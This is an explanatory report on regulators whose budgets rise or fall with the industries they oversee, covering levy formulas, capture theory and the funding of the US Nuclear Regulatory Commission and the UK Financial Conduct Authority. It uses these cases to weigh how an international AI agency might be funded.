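# Regulators whose budgets grow with the industry they oversee, and what they imply for funding an international AI agency

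## How regulators are paid, and when their income follows the size of an industry

A regulator is a public body with legal powers to license, inspect and penalise the firms in an industry. Some regulators are funded by general taxation, but many charge the firms they oversee, and some of those collect more money when the firms grow. The worry is that such a regulator may hesitate over decisions that would shrink the industry. Regulators in finance and other fields have worked under versions of this arrangement for decades. A levy on computing power or on AI companies' revenue is an obvious way to fund an international AI agency, but the agency's income could then rise with the activity it had to restrain.

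### Appropriations, fees and levies

An appropriation is money that a legislature gives an agency from general taxation, or authorises it to spend. A fee, in the narrow sense, is a payment for something the payer receives, such as a decision on a licence application. A levy is a compulsory charge on a whole class of firms to fund a public function, whether or not each firm receives a service in return. The levy base is the quantity used to calculate what each firm owes, such as revenue, assets, trades or, for AI, computing power. Cost recovery is the principle that such charges should cover the cost of regulating the firms, and no more.

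Regulators are commonly funded by industry. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, surveyed regulators in sectors such as energy, water and transport in 2021. Its chapter on the results, *Financial resources*, reports that half of 57 regulators were funded by fees alone, 28% by the national budget alone and 22% by a mixture. The OECD uses the word "fees" broadly, and most of those it counted are levies in the sense above, periodic charges on firms' revenue or activity. Four in five of the fee-funded regulators set their fees to recover their costs. Funding is more divided in banking. *Who pays for banking supervision*, a study of 90 supervisors, finds that central banks were more likely to run on public money and separate financial authorities on levies.

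Cost recovery sounds as if it rules out any gain from growth. Whether it does depends on which number the authorities fix first.

### Two funding rules

Write B for the regulator's annual budget, S for the levy base and r for the rate. Under budget-first funding somebody decides the budget, and the rate follows from it:

r = B / S

Under rate-first funding somebody fixes the rate, and the budget is whatever the rate yields:

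B = r × S

If a regulator has a budget of $100 million and its industry has revenue of $10 billion, the rate is 1% under either rule. The two rules give different results once the industry changes size.

| Levy base | Budget-first: rate | Budget-first: budget | Rate-first: rate | Rate-first: budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn (start) | 1% | $100m | 1% | $100m |
| $20bn (doubles) | 0.5% | $100m | 1% | $200m |
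| $5bn (halves) | 2% | $100m | 1% | $50m |

A budget-first regulator divides a set budget among firms, so when the industry doubles, the rate they pay falls by half. When the industry halves, the regulator keeps its staff and the remaining firms pay double the rate. A rate-first regulator's income doubles or halves with the industry. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority is budget-first, while FINRA, which oversees American brokers, is closer to rate-first.

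Two small British licensing bodies show what happens when a regulator that depends on fees has fewer licensees than expected. *Regulator fees* (Boleat, 2005) describes how the government planned the Gangmasters Licensing Authority, which licenses suppliers of farm and food labour, on the assumption that 4,000 licensees would each pay between £585 and £750 a year. Later research put the number nearer 1,000, and the authority, which had to cover its costs, proposed a flat fee of £2,130 or a sliding scale. The Security Industry Authority, which licenses guards and door staff, had planned for 129,573 licences in 2004/05 but cut that figure by 110,000 and lost £21 million of an expected £24 million in income. It was supposed to pay for itself, but after it saved £8 million, taxpayers covered the other £13 million through the Home Office.

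Many arrangements mix the rules, though Ireland's utilities regulator is purely budget-first. According to the OECD, it sets its own budget in the last quarter of each year, recovers it by levy, and counts any surplus or shortfall towards the next year's levy. Latvia combines a fixed rate with budget control. The law has set the utilities regulator's fee directly since 2017, but parliament also approves the budget. The excess goes into a Treasury account, and once the account passes 25% of fee revenue, the surplus goes back to the firms as a deduction. Belgium funds its energy regulator from an excise duty on electricity and gas, up to a budget that parliament approves. Industry growth therefore doesn't automatically enlarge the Latvian or Belgian regulator's budget. Whether it does so under any levy depends on who keeps the surplus when the levy's base grows faster than the regulator's costs.

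Growth can still help a budget-first regulator, though more slowly. If the base in the example doubles to $20 billion, the regulator can ask for $150 million and the rate still falls, to 0.75%. Few payers will fight a larger budget when their rate is falling. The increase may also be justified. *Funding*, an entry in the Regulation Body of Knowledge, an online reference work for regulators, lists the number of firms and customers among the things that determine how much money a regulator needs. A budget that has grown alongside an industry is therefore weak evidence of anything by itself.

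### What has to be true for the money to bias decisions

The claim that industry funding tilts a regulator towards growth needs three links, and it fails if any one of them is missing:

1. The regulator's income rises with the size of the industry.
2. The people who lead the regulator value that income.
3. Their decisions can noticeably change the industry's size, or keep a payer that would otherwise leave.

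The funding rule mostly determines how a regulator's income depends on the size of its industry. How the regulator's decisions relate to that size gets less attention than it should, and simple arithmetic can explain much of it.

Suppose the rate-first regulator again collects $100 million from a 1% levy, and a firm with $50 million in sales wants a lenient ruling that would raise its sales by a tenth. The ruling would add $5 million to the levy base and $50,000 to the regulator's income, or 0.05% of its budget. The actual gain would be smaller, because some of the new sales would come from competitors who pay the same levy. It is hard to believe that anyone at the regulator would risk a scandal for that amount.

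Now suppose that one firm accounts for 40% of the base and pays $40 million. A ruling that costs this firm a quarter of its revenue costs the regulator $10 million, a tenth of its budget, unless rivals pick up the business. If the firm can move to another country or another regulator, as American banks to some extent can, the regulator could lose the whole $40 million by displeasing it. Budget-first funding reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. If the firm leaves, the others must cover the $100 million budget from a base of $6 billion, so their rate rises from 1% to 1.67%, and they will complain to whoever approves the budget. Payer concentration, the share of income that comes from the largest payers, can therefore matter as much as the formula, and it is a bigger problem when firms can move.

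Decisions that apply to a whole industry are the other exception. Boleat gives the example of a sector with 2,000 companies, of which perhaps 600 survive the introduction of licensing. Removing the worst operators might be a triumph of public policy, but it is a financial crisis for a regulator that had counted on 2,000 licence fees. Boleat warns that, at the extreme, a regulator may have to trade off its standards against its own viability. He thinks this danger mainly affects small or new regulators, and that cost recovery works reasonably well in large sectors such as financial services and communications, where the charges are small relative to turnover and most firms cannot easily opt out.

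### Whether officials want larger budgets

The classic argument that officials seek larger budgets comes from the American economist William Niskanen. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), he listed what an official might care about: salary, perquisites, reputation, power, patronage, and how easy the bureau is to run or to change. He argued that all of these rise with the bureau's total budget. The budget is therefore a fair stand-in for the official's aims, even if the official has little interest in money and mostly wants to do good.

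In Niskanen's model, a bureau offers the legislature a whole programme for a total budget, to accept or reject, instead of selling its output by the unit. It also has what Miller and Moe, in their summary of the theory, call an effective monopoly over information about true costs. The bureau can then expand well past the point where additional work is worth what it costs, using the surplus value of its most useful work to cover the difference. With one illustrative set of demand and cost curves, Niskanen calculated that a bureau would produce about 167 units, compared with 100 for a competitive industry.

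Applied to regulators, the theory is awkward for the bias claim, because an official of this type who depends on appropriations should want too much regulation. That means more rules, more inspectors and more public advocacy for both. The official has the same reason to want a larger industry only when the agency is funded by a levy that grows with the industry. Even then the official's incentives are mixed, because the theory also counts reputation as a motive, and strictness is one way to earn it.

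The evidence that officials try to maximize their budgets is not strong. *Budget-Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (McGuire, 1981) used the budget-maximizing model to derive predictions about the demand for public services and for public-sector labour, and existing research supported neither set. *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat* (Johnson and Libecap, 1989) found no significant positive relationship between an agency's growth and salaries in a random sample of white-collar US federal employees. Civil service rules shielded most of these employees from swings in staffing and appropriations. According to *Bureaucrats, Budgets and the Growth of the State* (Dunleavy, 1985), Anthony Downs, a founder of the economic study of bureaucracy, argued that officials' conservatism limits how hard they pursue larger budgets.

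By contrast, *Are Bureaucrats Really Paid Like Bureaucrats* found that the senior public servants in its sample were rewarded for enlarging the organisations they managed. The paper could not rule out that they were rewarded because larger organisations are harder to run, but it presents empire-building as the better explanation. The two results are compatible, and the one about senior staff is more relevant here because agency heads, not clerks, decide how strict to be. Pay is only part of the motive to expand. Law & Liberty's *The Problem of Bureaucracy* emphasises status, arguing that officials like to work somewhere powerful and consequential. It seems safest to treat the motive as real but moderate, and likely to vary with how an agency pays and promotes its leaders.

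### Capture does not need a levy

A regulator can also favour an industry for reasons unrelated to its own budget. A regulator that serves the industry instead of the public is usually called captured. The best-known theorist of capture, the Chicago economist George Stigler, argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. He reasoned that a rule that costs each consumer a few dollars may be worth millions to each producer, so producers inform themselves, organise and lobby, while consumers sensibly do not bother. In return for the regulation it wants, the industry provides votes and resources such as campaign contributions to the political party, not the agency.

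Capture of this kind can happen to a regulator funded entirely by taxes, and a captured regulator need not want its industry to grow. Control over entry by new rivals is high on Stigler's list of what industries seek from the state. His examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. A regulator with a stake in growth would have welcomed new airlines and their fees. Stigler's closing advice is still relevant to funding. He saw no use in preaching to commissioners, and thought they would act differently only if their political support changed and their rewards were unrelated to their services to the industry.

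Sam Peltzman, Stigler's colleague, turned the argument into a more general model with a less extreme result. In Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, the regulator maximises net political support:

M = n·f − (N − n)·h

Here n is the number of people in the favoured group, N is the number of all voters, f is the chance that a favoured person gives support, and h is the chance that anyone else turns hostile. A larger transfer to the favoured group raises f, but it also raises h because the others pay for it. The regulator stops when another dollar would create as much opposition as support, which happens before the industry has got all it could have extracted. Once the regulator can also treat people within each group differently, no single economic interest controls the agency. Peltzman lists more deferential legislative budget committees among the rewards of a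 large majority, so a regulator funded by appropriations can also gain money by pleasing the people whose support it needs.

Later critics questioned how much the evidence for capture proved. In *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), a collection by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter objects to inferring a regulator's purpose from who benefits. A regulator has more data on old, large firms than on new ones, so it faces less uncertainty about them and may treat them more favourably for that reason alone. Under industry funding, the large, familiar firms are usually also the ones that pay the most, so their payments are not the only possible explanation for gentle treatment. But Carpenter takes seriously what he and David Moss call corrosive capture, in which an agency weakens a rule that was in the public interest. A regulator with a stake in its industry's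 growth would most plausibly be captured in this way. To prove that this has happened, one needs an independent account of what the public interest required.

### Two kinds of dependence

The case for industry funding is partly about fairness, since the firms whose activities call for oversight pay for it instead of taxpayers. It is also practical, because income can keep pace with the workload and the regulator need not compete with hospitals and schools for money every year. Boleat disputes the fairness argument, saying that the public is the main beneficiary of regulation. He adds that full cost recovery can push fees so high that a regulator cuts back on monitoring to keep them down.

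A tax-funded regulator also depends on whoever funds it. The OECD's *Being an Independent Regulator* (2016) warns that governments can influence such a regulator by cutting its resources, and can do so more easily when they set its budget annually. In a later OECD survey, 90% of regulators had annual budgets. In the United States, the White House budget office reviews many agencies' budget requests before Congress sees them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* (2017), this gives the administration significant input into an agency's size, scope and activities. *Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation* (Jamison, 2026) describes members of Congress telling agency leaders, "You belong to us."

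A levy also doesn't always end political control over a regulator's funding. Of the fee-funded regulators in the OECD survey, 45% could only propose their fees to a legislature or a ministry, while 43% set their own. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission depends on both politicians and industry, because Congress sets its budget and its licensees pay it. Full financial independence has disadvantages too. Carrigan and Poole (2015) credit independent regulators with more durable policy and deeper expertise, but list weaker public accountability and a risk of capture among the possible drawbacks.

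The OECD concluded in 2016 that the source of a regulator's money matters less than how the authorities determine, appropriate and spend it. The running example suggests that this depends on how many firms pay. A hostile legislature can cut the $100 million budget by a fifth in a single vote. Under a levy, a firm could cut it that much by leaving only if it made up at least a fifth of the levy base. The legislature is therefore the greater threat to a regulator's independence when thousands of firms share the levy, but the payers may well be the greater threat when three or four firms pay most of it.

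## The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission: Congress sets the budget and licensees pay it

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects US civilian nuclear reactors, fuel plants, waste storage sites and about 2,200 smaller users of radioactive material. Congress sets its budget each year, and the agency must then collect most of the money from its licensees. This makes it a budget-first regulator, with no direct gain from growth in nuclear power. Critics have nonetheless accused the NRC and its predecessor of favouring the industry, both before and after Congress made licensees pay. The case helps separate the effect of fees from the effects of a regulator's mandate and of political pressure.

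### Dividing the 2026 budget

Under the Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act (NEIMA), which became law in 2019, the agency must recover about 100% of its budget through fees, except for certain activities that taxpayers fund. These include support for states that regulate radioactive materials themselves, fee exemptions for universities and preparation for new types of reactor. The table follows the calculation in the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), for the year that ended in September 2026.

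| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total budget | $971.5m |
| Excluded activities | $152.6m |
| To recover from fees, after small billing adjustments | $818.8m |
| Of which hourly service fees | $188.2m |
| Of which annual fees | $630.6m |
| Power reactors' part of the annual fees | $527.6m |
| Annual fee for each of 95 reactors | $5.554m |

Service fees pay for work the NRC does for a single company, such as reviewing its application or inspecting its plant. The standard rate is $337 an hour, which the NRC calculates by dividing $788.9 million of salaries, support costs and overheads by the 2.34 million hours it expects its front-line staff to work. The rate rose from $318 in 2025, mainly because the agency lost about 121 front-line posts, largely through resignations, while its overheads hardly changed.

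Annual fees cover whatever is left, including research and rule-writing that no single company asked for, so they have to bring in more when service fees bring in less. For 2026 the NRC expected $15.5 million less in service fees from the power reactor class, partly because it had become quicker at renewing licences. That expected drop and a larger budget for reactor work raised the annual fee from $5.319 million to $5.554 million.

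The levy base is the number of operating reactors. Small modular reactors will pay on a sliding scale, but none is operating yet. The fee is the same whatever price a reactor's electricity sells for. Each reactor also pays $325,000 towards the oversight of spent fuel and decommissioning, which brings its annual fees to $5.879 million, or about 0.7% of what the NRC has to recover. A company with twenty reactors would pay about 14% of that total, before any service fees.

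### When reactors close or come back

If ten of the 95 reactors closed and the $527.6 million bill stayed the same, the other 85 would owe about $6.21 million each, an increase of $653,000, or 12%. In practice, the closures would eliminate some oversight costs, but they would also eliminate the service fees those plants' owners had paid. Research and rule-writing cost about as much for 85 reactors as for 95.

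| Reactors | Annual fee each | Case |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | $5.44m | Two more closed plants return |
| 95 | $5.55m | The 2026 fleet |
| 94 | $5.61m | The 2026 fleet without Palisades |
| 85 | $6.21m | Ten closures |
| 80 | $6.60m | Fifteen closures |

The reverse happened with the Palisades plant in Michigan, which had shut down but returned to an operational licensing basis in late fiscal 2025 and rejoined the class of operating reactors. Its return saved every other reactor about $59,000 in 2026. It brought the NRC no extra income, and the agency lists it among the factors that held down the cost of its reactor programme. Two more closed plants may follow: Duane Arnold in Iowa, and Crane in Pennsylvania, which was once part of Three Mile Island. Their owners and the owners of other reactors have a direct financial interest in their return, but the NRC does not.

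A cap in NEIMA could change this. As far as practicable, the annual fee per reactor may not exceed the 2015 fee adjusted for inflation, which came to $6.537 million in 2026. At present costs, the fee would exceed that limit if the fleet fell to 80 reactors. Each further closure would then reduce the maximum the NRC could collect by about $6.5 million, and Congress would have to cut the budget or make up the difference from taxes. The agency's fee income would depend on the size of the industry, much as under a rate-first levy.

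### Budgets and fees when the expected boom failed

The NRC's budget has followed the fortunes of nuclear power more closely than the formula alone would suggest. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agency prepared for a wave of new reactors in the 2000s. Its budget grew from $669 million in 2005 to more than $1 billion in 2010, and its staff from 3,100 to more than 4,000. By 2010 utilities had applied to build 28 reactors. Then the recession and cheap shale gas made most of these projects uneconomic, and in 2014 the NRC began to shrink.

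The country had 104 nuclear plants in 1998 and 94 operating reactors in fiscal 2025. The NRC's budget was $944.1 million in both 2024 and 2025 (NRC 2025), below its 2010 level even before adjusting for inflation. The 2026 fee per reactor is 15% lower in real terms than in 2015. If Congress had protected the budget while plants closed, fees for the remaining owners should have risen steadily.

The NRC gained money when the industry was expected to grow and lost it when the growth failed to arrive. Congress provided the extra money to hire people for the coming applications, before there were any new reactors to pay annual fees. An official who wanted a larger agency therefore had some reason to welcome the boom. But accidents also create work. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan led to a surge of safety reviews that kept NRC staff busy for several years, so an official could want a larger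 workload without wanting lenient decisions.

### From deficit reduction to fee caps

Congress made licensees pay to save public money. The NRC began charging annual fees in fiscal 1987, after a budget law required it to recover 33% of its budget. The requirement rose to at least 45% for 1988 and 1989. A 1990 deficit-reduction law raised it to about 100% from fiscal 1991, with some exclusions. Congress later lowered it by two percentage points a year, to 90% in 2005. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act (NEIMA) then restored it to about 100%, with a longer list of exclusions.

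The ADVANCE Act of 2024 made licensing cheaper for companies with advanced reactor designs, many of them start-ups with little capital. Their hourly fee is $154 instead of $337 because it covers only the direct salary costs of reactor safety staff. Taxpayers cover the excluded overheads, which came to $19.4 million in 2026. The act also required the NRC to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. The statement now includes "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of the technology.

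In May 2025 President Trump went further with Executive Order 14300, which called for fixed deadlines for licensing decisions, enforced by caps on hourly fees. The NRC adopted the caps in June 2026, effective October 1. Nuclear News' *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying of the proposal that the agency needed to "lower barriers for new technologies."

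Each type of application has a maximum charge, and the NRC sets a lower one where it expects a simpler review. It can raise the limit only if the applicant causes a substantial delay or a significant increase in work. If a review overruns for any other reason, the NRC cannot charge the excess to the applicant or to other licensees. The NRC says it does not expect such overruns. It also says the law's exclusions would let it deal with any that occur, which would in effect mean using taxpayers' money.

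Even groups that want more nuclear power object to the caps. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Public Comment on NRC's Fee Schedules* (2026) argues that the caps have no legal basis and no funding. The group warns that, because federal employees face penalties for spending money Congress has not provided, staff will avoid work that might exceed a cap and the NRC might reject an application. The Breakthrough Institute's *NRC Fee Reform Should Improve Performance, Not Impose Rigid Caps* objects that the cost of a review depends on technical problems that nobody can price in advance. The NRC replied that the caps would encourage its staff to find important safety issues early.

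The critics are right that the caps changed the NRC's incentives. Before the caps, the NRC earned an hourly fee for each extra hour of review. Now, once a review reaches its cap, the NRC earns nothing for further hours and must cover them from scarce public money. This gives the agency a financial reason to stop asking questions, whether or not the industry is growing. How strong that reason is will depend on how often reviews come near their caps.

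### The promoter that was also the regulator

The accusation of favouritism is much older than the fees. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) was responsible for both promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power. In 1955 one commissioner worried that the technology would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation." The following year the AEC's chairman revealed that he had agreed to attend the groundbreaking for Fermi 1, a new type of reactor near Detroit, before the AEC had finished the review needed to authorise construction. The AEC then granted the permit, although its advisory committee had found too little information to conclude that the reactor could run safely. Two of the reactor's 103 fuel assemblies later melted, without releasing radiation.

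As applications multiplied in the 1960s, the AEC's licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold while its staff grew by half. Supporters of nuclear power pressed the agency for faster licences, and critics pressed it for stricter rules. In 1974 Congress split the agency, giving the promotion of nuclear power to a new energy research body and safety regulation to the NRC.

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission said that the NRC, despite the split, retained "some of the old AEC promotional philosophy in key offices below the top." The NRC then became much stricter. It put two resident inspectors at every plant and issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978. Most of this change came before the NRC began charging annual fees. Fees therefore cannot explain the AEC's behaviour over Fermi 1 or the weaknesses that the commission found in 1979,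 and they probably do not explain the crackdown that followed.

### The budget threat of 1998

By the 1990s licensees were paying for nearly the whole agency, and they thought it was too intrusive. In a 1994 study that several utilities commissioned, 41% of the plant employees surveyed reported retribution from the NRC for not going along with its requests. The study also found that inspectors often demanded more than the rules required.

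Senate appropriators sided with the industry in 1998. Jackson (1998), in *Statement by the Chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, warned that their proposal would eliminate more than 700 of the NRC's 2,934 staff, including nearly 40% of those working on reactor safety. She noted that several of the criticisms behind it were longstanding industry complaints. Senator Pete Domenici threatened to cut the budget by a third unless the agency concentrated on the most important risks, which Jackson said it was already starting to do. In *Outdated NRC Regulatory Process Diverts Nuclear Industry Resources from Safety Focus*, the head of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's main lobby group, urged Congress to authorise the NRC's budget only one year at a time until the agency reformed.

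The pressure had an effect. The NRC told senators in its *High-Level Waste Testimony* (1999) that their July 1998 hearing had played an important role in speeding up changes already under way. In 2000 it introduced a new oversight system that graded problems by their significance for safety. The nuclear safety critic David Lochbaum, quoted in San Onofre Safety's *Congress told NRC stop enforcing regulations or we'll cut your budget* (2012), dated the end of aggressive regulation to the budget threat. That may be too harsh on the new system, which Longstreth and colleagues note won praise from industry and from a former director of nuclear safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the NRC.

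The episode shows how budget-first funding can work against a regulator. Because licensees paid nearly all of the budget, they would have received most of the savings from cutting it. Every $10 million cut from the reactor programme saves each of today's 95 reactors about $105,000 a year. Taxpayers have little money at stake. A fee-funded agency therefore faces payers who want it to be small and can lobby the legislators who set its budget.

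### The delayed shutdown at Davis-Besse

The best-documented accusation of leniency came soon afterwards. In August 2001 the NRC asked plants where the tubes passing through the reactor lid were at high risk of cracking to inspect those tubes by December 31 or explain why it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until a refuelling shutdown at the end of March. NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the plant, but then agreed to a shutdown by February 16, 2002. Soon after the plant shut down, FirstEnergy discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a pineapple-sized cavity into the six-inch steel lid. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained there, and it was bulging and showed signs of cracking.

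The NRC's inspector general, an internal watchdog, concluded in December 2002 that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The inspector general linked the decision to one of the NRC's performance goals, reducing unnecessary regulatory burden.

Meserve (2003), then the NRC's chairman, rejected this on behalf of the whole commission. He wrote that the expert staff had unanimously agreed that a short delay posed no significant safety concern, and that the NRC's original request had let plants justify a later date. The cracks were within the range that staff had predicted. He argued that it was unfair to judge the decision by the corrosion, because nobody at the NRC had known about it.

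Meserve's point about hindsight is reasonable, but it does not answer the criticism from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), the NRC had no guidance for shutdown decisions and did not properly document this one. Its risk estimate was too low but still exceeded the level the agency generally accepted. That was true on the day of the decision, regardless of the lid's condition. GAO also found that NRC inspectors had seen signs of leakage and corrosion without recognising their importance. The NRC (2004) complained that GAO's draft report lacked balance.

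The inspector general's findings cover FirstEnergy's finances but not the NRC's own income. Fees would have been a weak motive in any case, because the annual fee per operating reactor is flat and a six-week shutdown costs the regulator nothing. A reactor can count as a payer even when it isn't running, as Palisades did in 2026 while it was still preparing to restart. The goal of reducing regulatory burden is a better explanation. The 1998 confrontation with Congress may have strengthened that goal, though the inspector general did not trace it back that far.

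### Overcharging, leniency and political control

Industry still complains that the NRC costs too much. Companies and groups that commented on the 2026 fees questioned the size of the budget, and one asked why overheads had stayed nearly flat although many staff had left. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance argues that application fees discourage innovation and that the public should pay for an agency that acts in the public interest. NIRS, an anti-nuclear group that campaigns on safety, says by contrast that the NRC let FirstEnergy put production ahead of safety at the Davis-Besse plant.

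Both complaints can be true, because an agency can waste its licensees' money on minor violations and still miss a hole in a reactor lid. In 1997 the inspector general found that strict enforcement of every rule had drawn attention to matters of little importance for safety, while GAO faulted the NRC for tolerating declining performance at some plants. High fees are therefore poor evidence that a regulator is tough.

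Since 2025 the strongest pressure for growth has come from the White House. In the executive order, the president accused the NRC of "throttling nuclear power development" by guarding against remote risks and ignoring the dangers of other energy sources. The administration also fired a commissioner. According to E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence*, Energy Department officials now sit on the NRC steering board that carries out the order. This weakens the separation Congress made in 1974, when it gave the promotion of nuclear power to the department's predecessor and its regulation to the NRC. Two Democratic commissioners expressed concern about whether the agency could still protect the public amid staff shortages and challenges to its independence, according to E&E News' *Takeaways from the big Senate NRC hearing*.

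Faster licensing does not prove that safety has suffered. The NRC finished its technical review of a construction permit for TerraPower, an advanced reactor company, nine months early and 11% under budget, which may reflect better management. But if political pressure does weaken the NRC's judgement, changing who pays for the agency will not be enough to protect that judgement. Longstreth and colleagues want to replace fees with general taxation. That would remove the licensees' financial interest in a smaller NRC, but Congress would still set the budget and the president could still change the agency's priorities.

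## The UK Financial Conduct Authority: dividing a set budget according to firm size

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates how banks, insurers, brokers, fund managers and lenders in the UK treat their customers and behave in financial markets. Like the NRC, it starts from a budget and divides the bill among the firms it oversees. But the FCA's own board sets that budget, and the FCA charges most firms partly by size, whereas the NRC charges every large reactor the same. Since 2023 the FCA has also had a legal duty to support economic growth, so it would have a reason to want growth even if growth did not affect its income.

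### From the budget to a firm's bill

The FCA starts with its annual funding requirement, the amount it needs to recover for the year. For 2026/27, this is £788.9 million. In its March consultation, the FCA (2026) put its core running costs at £754.8 million, up 1%. The other £34.1 million pays for projects such as new rules for cryptoassets. The FCA then splits the total between fee blocks, which are groups of firms doing similar business. It mostly repeats the previous year's split, except where a project concerns particular blocks.

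Each block has its own levy base, which is a measure of firm size. Banks report deposits (strictly, "modified eligible liabilities"), insurers report premiums and liabilities, and financial advisers report income. The FCA sets each block's rate by dividing the block's budget by the total its firms report. Most authorised firms pay a minimum fee, usually £2,200, and those above a size threshold also pay the rate. Some groups, such as small payment companies, pay a flat fee instead. Penalties that the FCA retained from the previous year then reduce the total bill by £72.4 million.

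The table gives final figures for five blocks from the July policy statement of the FCA (2026).

| Fee block | Size measure | Change in base | Change in block's budget | Change in rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit takers | Deposits | +5.6% | +2.5% | −3.1% |
| Portfolio managers | Funds managed | +10.8% | +0.9% | −6.4% |
| General insurance brokers | Income | +6.3% | +1.3% | −5.1% |
| Firms dealing as principal | Number of traders | −1.9% | +1.3% | +3.2% |
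| Claims management companies | Turnover | −12.1% | +1.9% | +17.8% |

Deposit takers reported £4.2 trillion of deposits, 5.6% more than a year earlier. The budget for their fee block rose more slowly, from £100.1 million to £102.7 million, so the basic rate fell 3.1%, from £16.605 to £16.092 per £1 million of deposits. That is slightly more than the 2.9% fall implied by the budget and deposit totals, because thresholds and surcharges mean that not every pound of deposits counts equally. If the FCA had kept the previous year's average rate, the block would have owed about £105.7 million, or £3 million more.

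Firms dealing as principal, which trade with their own money, pay according to how many traders they employ. The total number of traders fell from 8,402 to 8,242 while the block's budget rose from £69.6 million to £70.5 million, so the charge per trader rose from £8,643 to £8,923. If the charge had stayed the same, the FCA would have collected about £1.3 million less from this block than before.

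Rates can climb quickly for firms in a declining block. The rate for claims management companies, which pursue compensation for consumers, had already risen by 15.5% in 2025/26 after their turnover dropped by 9.4%, according to the FCA. The two increases together come to 36%. These companies now pay £17.70 per £1,000 of turnover above the threshold, while financial advisers pay £2.70 per £1,000 of income.

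The FCA also recovers shortfalls in the fees it collects by charging firms more later. In 2025/26 the income of mortgage brokers and similar firms grew by 2.4%, as much as their block's budget, but their fee rate still rose by 4.1% because the block had underpaid by £1.25 million the year before. A good or bad year for the industry doesn't automatically change how much the FCA can spend.

The FCA has made small exceptions to this method. Until 2025 it charged firms a fixed amount for each "appointed representative", a business that operates under another firm's authorisation. The charge started at £250 and had reached £289 by 2024. The FCA replaced it with a rate calculated from a set budget, because income from the fixed charge depended on the number of representatives rather than the cost of overseeing them.

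A newer exception covers PISCES platforms, which host occasional trading in private companies' shares. Because there would be few operators at first, a normal budget-first rate would have charged the start-up costs to those that joined earliest. The FCA's *Regulatory fees and levies* (2025) instead proposed a rate fixed for five years, later set at £8 per £1,000 of income above £500,000. If the market grows faster than expected, the FCA will recover its costs sooner, and it will review the rate after the five years. The FCA took the same approach when it began regulating consumer credit in 2014. These cases suggest that a rate-first levy can make sense for a very young industry if someone fixes the costs it is meant to cover in advance.

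### Risk, scale and the problem of counting traders

The FCA says that it takes account of how risky each sector is when it divides its budget between blocks, while it divides each block's share according to the size of each firm's business. Two firms of the same size in the same block therefore usually pay the same, even if one is much more reckless.

Banks are a partial exception. The FCA concentrates its supervision on the largest, so it adds 25% to the rate on deposits between £1.58 billion and £13.4 billion, and 65% to the rate on deposits above that. A bank with £1 billion of deposits owes about £15,900 on them, before the minimum fee and any discount. A bank with 100 times the deposits owes about £2.56 million, which is 160 times as much. Firms that hold clients' money and assets instead get discounts of 25% and 50% on larger holdings, because the FCA's effort does not rise in proportion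 to the sums held. The largest firms still pay 82% of that block's costs.

In 2001 the FCA's predecessor proposed charging these firms by their number of traders. It had wanted to charge them according to the risk in their trading positions, but many of them, including the British branches of overseas firms, did not calculate that figure. The FCA says automated and high-frequency trading have since made the headcount "increasingly unreliable" as a measure of activity. A firm that replaces 100 traders with software can save about £892,000 a year in fees while trading as much as before. Because the block's budget stays the same, the firm's competitors pay the difference.

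In November 2023 the FCA proposed a replacement for most of these firms, using figures they already report for capital rules. It would have combined three measures: market risk, daily trading flow and the risk that a trading partner defaults. Because the three differ in scale, the FCA proposed to weight each one:

weight = (sum of the three industry totals ÷ 3) ÷ that measure's industry total

If the industry totals were 300, 100 and 150, the weights would be 0.61, 1.83 and 1.22, and each measure would make up a third of the new base. Some firms' data had misplaced decimal points, which produced false changes of more than 1,000% from one quarter to the next, so the FCA planned to use the median of each firm's quarterly figures. Its early analysis also found that some firms would face much higher fees. Two years later it was still looking for a fair alternative, and the 2026/27 fees are still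 based on the number of traders.

Income is easier to define than trading risk, but it can also fail to reflect the activity that needs oversight. Shops that arrange credit for customers often earn nothing from the loan, because they profit from selling the sofa or television. The FCA assigns them a notional income, which it proposed in 2023 to set at 5% of the amount lent. The earlier formula added the Bank of England's interest rate to that 5%, so the notional income nearly doubled when rates rose, without any additional lending.

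"Targeted support", a new service in which firms suggest investments or pension choices to groups of similar customers, may create a similar gap. Some firms will offer it free and earn their money elsewhere. The FCA warned that these firms might contribute too little to the separate levies that fund complaint handling and compensation. A levy on AI revenue would have the same problem with a company that gave its models away.

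### Who carries the cost within a block

Changing the minimum fee moves costs between small and large firms. In 2023 about 34,500 firms paid only minimum fees, and the FCA thought those fees no longer covered the basic cost of regulating a firm. It has since raised the standard minimum from £1,500 to £2,200. A firm with a limited consumer credit licence and no more than £10,000 of credit-related income paid £350 in 2023/24 and now pays £1,100, at least 11% of that income. For many such firms credit is a sideline, so the fee may be a small part of their total revenue. A lender with a full licence and £100 million of credit income pays about £144,000, or 0.14% of that income.

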